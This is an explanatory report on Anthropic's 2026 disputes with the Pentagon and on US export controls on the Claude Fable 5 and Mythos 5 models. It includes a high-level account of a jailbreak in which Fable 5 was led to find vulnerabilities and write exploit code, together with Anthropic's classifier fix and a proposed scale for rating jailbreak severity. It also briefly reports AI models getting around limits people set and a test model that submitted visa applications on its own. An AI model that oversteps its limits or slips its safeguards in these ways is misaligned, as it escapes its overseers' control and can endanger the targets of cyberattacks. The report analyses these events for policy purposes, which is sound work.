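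Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This largely answers the complaint about a veto, because a company that refuses a job and helps its replacement take over does not prevent the job from being done. The answer would be weaker if every leading developer refused the same job. The military would then have no good alternative, and a few executives would in effect be setting defence policy.

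### Can Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the model might contain hidden "backdoors". Judge Lin found nothing in the government's records to explain how this could happen. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military's systems, the company cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

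The appeals court in Washington was more worried about the next version of Claude. Anthropic trains its values into each new model, and the judges wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both courts have a point. The Pentagon could keep running the Claude it has, but models are improving so quickly that that version would soon be outdated.

The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. These tests should catch a model that often refuses ordinary military work. They are less likely to catch a refusal that appears only in rare situations, and probably no amount of testing could rule one out.

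The government told Judge Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the department. But any supplier could do this. If the government is right, signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the danger, and Anthropic's refusal to sign is weak evidence that it was more dangerous than its competitors. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, Claude did raise real concerns about vendor reliability, but the designation went beyond what the law allows.

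### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that are easy to confuse. Congress wrote both to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but defined the risk in different words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military procurement law from around 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
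| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

#### California

Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without them.

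Much of Anthropic's evidence came from Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also counted against the government, since Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's statement and before the formal process had begun. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin did not believe this, because the same two prohibitions had been in place for two years while officials gave the company security clearances and praised its work.

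She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk, that the government should have heard from the company before acting, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The law requires a finding that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the records did not show which ones the department had considered. The Northern District of California order leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

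#### Washington

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, concerned the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The result depended heavily on the word "manipulate", which Anthropic argued implies bad intent, like the words around it. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority chose a plainer dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow".

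On this reading, the case against Anthropic is that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks and therefore controls how the product operates in a way that denies the user some of its functions. The judges accepted that Anthropic did this with "noble intentions" but thought its motives were irrelevant to the definition.

The best argument for the majority is probably the change in wording shown in the table above. When Congress wrote the later law, it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and judges usually assume that such changes mean something. But the dictionary meaning is broad enough to cover a company that makes a printer reject other brands of ink, since that company also controls a product so as to deny a function. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available,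 but the majority did not examine that finding very closely. It accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind is evidence against the dictionary reading.

The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. It agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for that advocacy. The court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older, narrower law, but the two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from much of the same evidence, including Michael's memo. This may be partly because they were judging different acts. Refusing a contract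 term is a plausible reason to remove Claude from military systems, but a much weaker reason to forbid an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude in its payroll department, the kind of ban Judge Lin was also considering.

"In our Republic," Katsas wrote for the majority, the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

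Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny reported that she also considered whichever company replaced Anthropic, which would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. The government could then have used a law against spies and saboteurs to win contract negotiations.

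### What the other companies' terms bind them to

Hegseth's January order exempted no supplier, so any new AI contract with OpenAI, Google or xAI should contain the "any lawful use" language. At the February meeting he told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which reportedly included a "safety layer", within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was not a neutral observer, since he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless supported Anthropic in a court brief they filed in their personal capacities.

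A contract for "all lawful uses" mostly commits the military to obeying the law, which it had to do anyway. A company can add that its model is not for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the strength of that limit depends on its wording. A flat prohibition, like Anthropic's, applies even where no law forbids the use, while a promise to follow existing law and policy changes whenever they do. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, and a defense secretary can generally rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

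Unlike contractual limits, technical limits can stop a use that the contract permits. But a safety layer that blocked a lawful military request would control the product to deny a function, which is how the majority in Washington described what Anthropic does. OpenAI's safety layer may therefore protect the company's principles only until it first blocks a use the Pentagon wants.

The gap between Anthropic's terms and its rivals' may be smaller in daily use than the dispute suggests. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so even its flat prohibitions depended on officers being willing to respect them. The prohibitions would mainly have given a conscientious officer or lawyer a term to cite, and put the department in breach of contract if misuse became known.

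### The case in late 2026

In March, five months before her final ruling, Judge Lin suspended the government-wide ban and the designation under the older law. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if all the measures stood.

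Meanwhile, the government kept dealing with the company. In April, according to news reports in the California case, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence explaining why it would want to work with a supplier it considered an intolerable risk. Two months later, another department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline.

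On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order had been on hold in another appeals court until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else.

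## What reasons do governments give for controls?

In the contract dispute, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's models would do too little for the American military. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for a different reason. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, he wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

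His colleagues gave other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had been leading the government's response to Mythos largely because attacks using it could threaten the global financial system. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Foreign spying, attacks on the financial system and an uncooperative company are different problems, and an order that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

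No official has set out the whole argument for controls step by step. Pieced together from what they have said, it runs roughly like this:

1. The model can do something dangerous.
2. It gives attackers more than they can already get elsewhere.
3. Releasing it would put that ability in hostile hands.
4. A control would keep it from them for long enough to matter.
5. What the control prevents is worth more than what the control costs.
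6. The government is fit to hold the power.

Officials mostly justify controls by pointing to the danger, which is also the easiest part of the case to show. The UK AI Security Institute's tests leave little doubt that the best models can break into networks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the government had received information pointing to "an urgent cybersecurity risk" and was right to act on it. But a dangerous model can still be a poor candidate for control, for instance because three other models have the same capabilities.

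Releasing a model does not always put it in hostile hands, either. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a limited group, yet Lutnick's order covered it too. The worry there must be "diversion", the export-control term for goods that end up with someone other than the approved buyer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that two weeks later Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, after his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and he had found the safeguards appropriate.

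Suppose a model raises the chance of a $20 billion attack on the banks this year by two percentage points, and a control would prevent half of that extra risk. The control is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $200 million, on average. If attackers can get the same help from another model, the control prevents almost none of the extra risk, so it is worth almost nothing but its costs stay the same. The size of the possible disaster, which officials often stress, therefore can't justify a control by itself. Researchers call the harm a model adds beyond other available tools its marginal risk, which is much harder to measure than the model's ability.

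### Five aims that get mixed together

Governments also argue differently depending on whom they have in mind. Officials have pursued at least five aims, often several in the same speech or document.

| Aim | Who should go without, or go first | A control that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop criminals | Anyone with criminal intent, of any nationality | Safeguards, identity checks, prosecution |
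| Deny rival states | Foreign governments and their AI companies | Export licences, protection of the weights |
| Help defenders | Software makers, banks and hospitals go first | A delay before general release |
| Equip the state's own forces | Military and intelligence agencies go first | Early government access |
| Keep AI under human control | Nobody in particular | Tests and incident reports inside the company |

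#### Criminals

US officials worry that "bad actors" could exploit weaknesses in the software of banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a section headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors" that directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone "who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", a provision that punishes misuse without restricting the model itself.

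Taking away the strongest models is harder to justify on this ground, because the criminals of autumn 2026 mostly exploited known weaknesses, often with cheap open models. A rule based on nationality would serve the aim even less well, since a fraudster in Ohio would keep his access while a hospital in Denmark would lose it.

#### Rival states

The reason given in Lutnick's letter was much narrower than its effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order shut out all foreign nationals. The order also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

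China can also build its own models. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, expected Chinese systems with fewer guardrails to match Fable 5 within months, and American export controls cannot restrict those systems. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, wrote that Beijing "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Arms Control Association).

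A better argument for denying rivals even hosted access is that they could use it for distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Executive Order 14409 is also meant to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". But distillation is a reason to look for suspicious bulk use, and it would apply to any good model, whether or not the model could break into a computer.

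#### Defenders, and the state's own forces

Two days after Trump signed the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued for giving the government a head start. He said he was worried about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, citing Mythos as an example. He suggested that companies whose models had a "weaponization capability" could let the government examine those models for 30 days to look for weak points in places like electricity grids and public hospitals (Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with help from industry, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

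This is probably the most persuasive of the five aims, since the goal is only to gain time before the ability spreads. However, 30 days is less time than users customarily get just to install a patch.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say what the government's 30 days are for. The government could therefore use them for spying as well as defense. An agency that finds a flaw in a popular program can tell the maker, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on other countries. The National Security Agency has reasons to do either, because it protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. Defenders gain nothing from a flaw the agency keeps to itself. The government has an established process for weighing such choices, but it works largely in secret.

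The administration openly wants the best models for its own forces. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a presidential memorandum signed that June says AI should secure "technological overmatch against every adversary". This is a reason to give the military access, but it is a reason to restrict everyone else only if the advantage would disappear once others had the model.

#### Loss of human control

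Klare lists "rogue behavior", in which models got around limits people had set, among the developments that made the administration rethink its hands-off policy. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, took up this concern in October, when it held its first official meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. The task force's leaders, who include Michael, warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

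Restricting customers does little about this danger, because a model may misbehave during testing, before it has any customers. Controls on training and on the developer's own use of the model would help. So far the task force has moved only towards incident reporting, and Michael is building the system for it. Nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

### Cyber ability carries the argument

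Executive Order 14409 still covers a model based only on its cyber ability. The task force's study also covers biosecurity and "dual-use applications", but it doesn't impose any restrictions.

The order does not mention autonomous weapons, but the June memorandum tells the defense secretary to update the department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The White House presents this update as part of adopting AI faster and keeping it accountable, never as a reason to keep a model off the market. The memorandum does restrict companies by requiring agencies to make sure that no supplier can, without prior approval, disable or modify a system that American forces depend on. The Pentagon had this worry about Claude.

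Disinformation is missing too. The White House's summary comes closest when it promises that national security agencies will never use AI "to censor free speech". An American official who withheld a model because of what it might persuade people to believe would soon face a First Amendment lawsuit. The evidence for such a control would also be poor, since propagandists don't need the best models.

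The official American case for controls therefore leaves out much of what worries critics of military AI, such as hasty targeting and fake crowds online. People who support controls because of those dangers have little reason to expect the current ones to address them.

### What it costs and who decides

In May Trump pulled an earlier version of the order, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to longform.social. The version he signed gave the government a much shorter review.

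Controls also hinder defenders. CEPA objected that the government was asking Anthropic to weaken the same technique that helps a defender patch a flaw. Controls do diplomatic harm too. The administration runs a programme to sell American AI abroad, and Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, said the June order, imposed "arbitrarily and abruptly", showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quoted him in the week that other G7 countries were discussing how to rely less on American companies. If allies switch to Chinese open-weight models as a result, China will gain customers from a control meant to deny it an advantage.

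Controls also raise the question of who should hold power over AI. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes an unattractive choice between companies with "huge commercial incentives" and governments that may make important decisions in secret. Elected officials have the better claim in principle, because a company that profits from releasing a model is badly placed to judge the risk to everyone else.

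Officials' use of the power weakens that claim. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the June order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to win approval for a model as capable as Mythos. Smith, who thought the government was right to act, said it had found only "one regulatory tool it could use". That partly excuses the choice of tool but doesn't explain the lack of published standards.

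Officials' later remarks are more troubling. In September Lutnick explained in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) why he now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." In October Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A control imposed because a model is dangerous should end when the model becomes safer or the danger becomes commonplace, but Lutnick and Michael described a control that ends when the company behaves. Both remarks also have an innocent reading, since a regulator reasonably trusts a company more if it fixes faults quickly, and Michael's example was a jailbroken model that, by his account, Anthropic had refused to pull back. But Michael had also handled the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, which is a good reason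 to want someone independent to assess the model.

### The case from outside government

Some of the strongest arguments for state control came from people outside government. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI might do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. He argued that automated researchers would then quickly build systems far more capable than people, and that the first country to have them would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought the leading laboratories were protecting their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He expected the US government to end up running the effort, and wanted America far enough ahead that it could slow down and work on safety.

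He argues that denying AI to rivals also helps keep it under human control, because a lead over China would leave time for safety work. This mainly supports guarding weights and research methods. It gives much less support to an order like Lutnick's, which cut off hosted access, because someone who uses a chatbot over the internet obtains neither. An obvious objection is that China would see the American effort and race harder.

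Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made that objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They borrow from nuclear strategy. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they would track advanced chips much as governments track nuclear material, guard the weights of the most capable models and require safeguards. They don't expect this to stop China. They rely on deterrence between great powers, because each state could sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, for example with a cyberattack on its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

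If they are right, Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping the technology from terrorists even while they compete. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is a weak point in the argument. Inspectors can count warheads and measure uranium, but a state may not be able to tell how close its rival is to a decisive advance in AI. If it guesses wrong, it could start the conflict that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

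AI companies have also asked for controls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In an essay published a few days before Lutnick's order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that posed unacceptable risks. SE Gyges (2026) concluded in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* that the company had directly asked for what happened to it. This is about half right, because Amodei did ask for a power to stop releases, but he wanted a third party to assess the model first and the law to limit the power to four specific risks. Lutnick issued his order without a public assessment and cited military intelligence as the reason.

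### Do the leading companies want protection from competitors?

Sceptics have long suspected that companies ask for rules to burden their competitors. An analysis of more than 1,400 responses to the Biden administration's AI proposals, described by The Information, found that companies were pursuing their own interests. Michael hinted at the same thing when he spoke of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals don't do it first.

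Just Security gives the most detailed version of this charge. The order lets developers and the government choose "trusted partners" together, but it doesn't define the term or say how long their early access may last. It tells Treasury and other agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no one else. The leading companies could therefore help write the rules and then benefit from the government's endorsement, which Just Security compares to "guarding the door". Lawyers at A&O Shearman quickly advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" in the hope of being chosen. OpenAI planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations, and one of its executives told Politico that no single laboratory should be "making that decision unilaterally".

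The objection is a good argument against the design of the order, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Companies can profit from warnings about a danger, and the warnings may still be correct. June's events also don't fit the objection well. Anthropic was the first company to lose its models, and soon afterwards OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. OpenAI told the government that such reviews were not sustainable. Companies that wanted a friendly regulator had not got one, although they may get better treatment once they learn how to satisfy it.

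Competition among the companies that use frontier models may need more attention than competition among those that build them. A start-up that is years from the frontier has no covered model to submit, so the review doesn't burden it. But a small security firm that competes with a "trusted partner" could be at a serious disadvantage, because its rival would have a far better tool for finding bugs for as long as the early access lasted. Published criteria and a fixed end date would remove much of the rival's advantage while still giving defenders a head start.

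### What calling something a threat does

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, uses the term "securitisation" for the process by which an ordinary issue becomes a matter of security. On this theory, someone with authority declares that something people value, such as the nation or its economy, faces a threat to its existence, and asks for emergency measures. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take steps "outside the normal bounds of political procedure"; otherwise, the declaration is only an attempt at securitisation. Calling something a security issue is thus a little like making a promise, because saying the words in the right circumstances changes what people may do.

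The theory explains how an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation could restrict two models in June 2026 without seeming to change its mind, because it was responding to a threat rather than regulating an industry. It also explains how the administration could act so quickly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, while a rule that went through the usual notice and comment would have taken months. Michael's phrase "cyber weapons" helps justify this speed, since few people think a company should sell weapons to the public before the paperwork is settled. Anthropic had itself made it easier to treat the models as a threat by announcing that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

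Executive Order 14409 fits the theory less well. Its wording is mild ("new national security considerations") and the review it sets up is voluntary. Lutnick's letter looks much more like an emergency measure, but only a handful of officials saw it before the press obtained it, so the public had no chance to accept or reject its claim beforehand. The case illustrates a criticism often made of the theory, that it is vague about whose acceptance counts.

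The theory also can't settle whether Mythos was dangerous, and it wasn't meant to. Officials would use much the same words about a real threat and an imaginary one. It also can't show that the emergency measure was a mistake, because a government that learns of an imminent attack on the banks should not wait for public comments. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, but that is a judgement about how to govern, and someone can accept their description without sharing it. Their work is still useful because it suggests checking whether the exceptional power ends with the emergency. Commerce lifted its controls within three weeks, but in October Michael was still recommending them as a way to manage companies.

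### What the public wants

Most Americans say they want rules for AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

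But in the same Pew survey, 62% of respondents had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Many people therefore think AI needs controlling but doubt that their government will do it well. Most respondents also doubted companies.

These answers support the 2026 controls less than they appear to. Both surveys came before Mythos, and neither asked whether a commerce secretary should be able to withdraw a model by private letter. The phrase "rules for AI safety" could mean anything from privacy law to a ban. People also tend to approve of safety when a pollster describes the tradeoff in general terms, and might answer differently if it meant losing a tool they used at work.

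## What happened when the United States cut off two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, in any country, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and no court ever ruled on whether he had the power to impose it.

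Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with its strongest safeguards yet, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

### Eighteen days

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
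| 12 June | Officials demand a shutdown by phone; Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m.; both models are offline by about 10 p.m. |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement; Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress send Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
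| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic puts Fable 5 back on sale |

Security officials distrusted Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces part of this distrust to Project Glasswing. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might be linked to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications firm soon after officials asked it to, according to a source close to the company. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls, so the jailbreak may have prompted the letter without being its only cause.

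The warning began with a scheduled call between Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and White House officials about something else. Jassy mentioned that his researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the officials told him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did the same day. He added that the cyber abilities of every leading model worried him, including those from other laboratories. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a ban.

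White House officials then asked the NSA to help check the finding. The agency said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

### Did Anthropic refuse?

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m., to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Officials told Fox Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White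 House within 15 minutes.

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's case on X that weekend. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported him as saying that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published earlier, on the evening of the shutdown, said the government had given the company "only" verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak and called the affair a misunderstanding.

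Some of this conflict comes from the word "refused". Anthropic plainly did not take the models down when officials phoned, because otherwise Lutnick would not have needed to send a letter. But its side denies refusing to fix anything. Both accounts can be true if the company was willing to work on the fault but wanted to keep selling the model meanwhile. That would also explain the official complaint about a "lack of seriousness", since a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that pausing access would have been enough to avoid the controls.

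Ninety minutes was very little time for Anthropic to repair a fault that the caller wouldn't describe. But the company probably knew more about the fault than its complaint about the phone call suggests, because Amazon had promptly told it about the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan. By that evening, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. That order, however, set up a voluntary process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, gave Congress a more sober explanation in July. In testimony covered by S&P Global, he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part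 of Commerce, does such assessments, but Commerce does not appear to have published one for Fable 5.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic gave its fullest account of the evidence on 30 June, after reviewing it with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company's first statement had mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code. That omission matters because writing an exploit is closer to an attack than finding a bug is.

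Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

These are a company's tests of its own product in the middle of a dispute, and Anthropic gave no success rates. Those rates matter because a model that finds a flaw on the first attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth, even if both can find it. Still, one outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, came to a similar view after reading Amazon's report, which she got from Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the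 report, and she thought the model had given the kind of help that defenders need. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Officials described something much worse, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Nothing made public so far supports a claim that strong, though the NSA may have seen or tried things that were not in Amazon's report.

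The government has a better argument that doesn't depend on those descriptions. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, and outsiders got past part of them within two days of the release. Given that ability, someone might reasonably worry about the next jailbreak, however modest the first one was. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

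The evidence against this worry is that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, Commerce's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate.

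### What the repair does

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase adds up for heavy users. If the classifier wrongly blocked one extra request in 200, a software team sending 2,000 requests a day would get ten more refusals each day.

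When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic's own evidence was that Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could already find the same vulnerabilities, so the repair probably denied attackers very little. It did make Fable 5's safeguards work as designed, which may have been what the government wanted to see.

### Scoring the jailbreak

The dispute was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria and combines the scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The third column below applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, as far as the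 public evidence allows.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker models can do everything in the report |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Above zero, since it turned up several vulnerabilities, but only one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Unclear; there was one demonstration and no reported attack |
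| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Fairly high if five other companies found it too; low if Amazon alone did and kept it private |

Under the draft rules, the zero for capability gain in the first row ends the scoring, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever the other rows contain. If an NSA analyst instead thought Fable 5 found the flaws much faster than the weaker models and gave capability gain one point, the other three scores would count and the jailbreak could be rated higher.

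Stopping at zero makes sense because a jailbreak that unlocks only what everyone already has adds no risk. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

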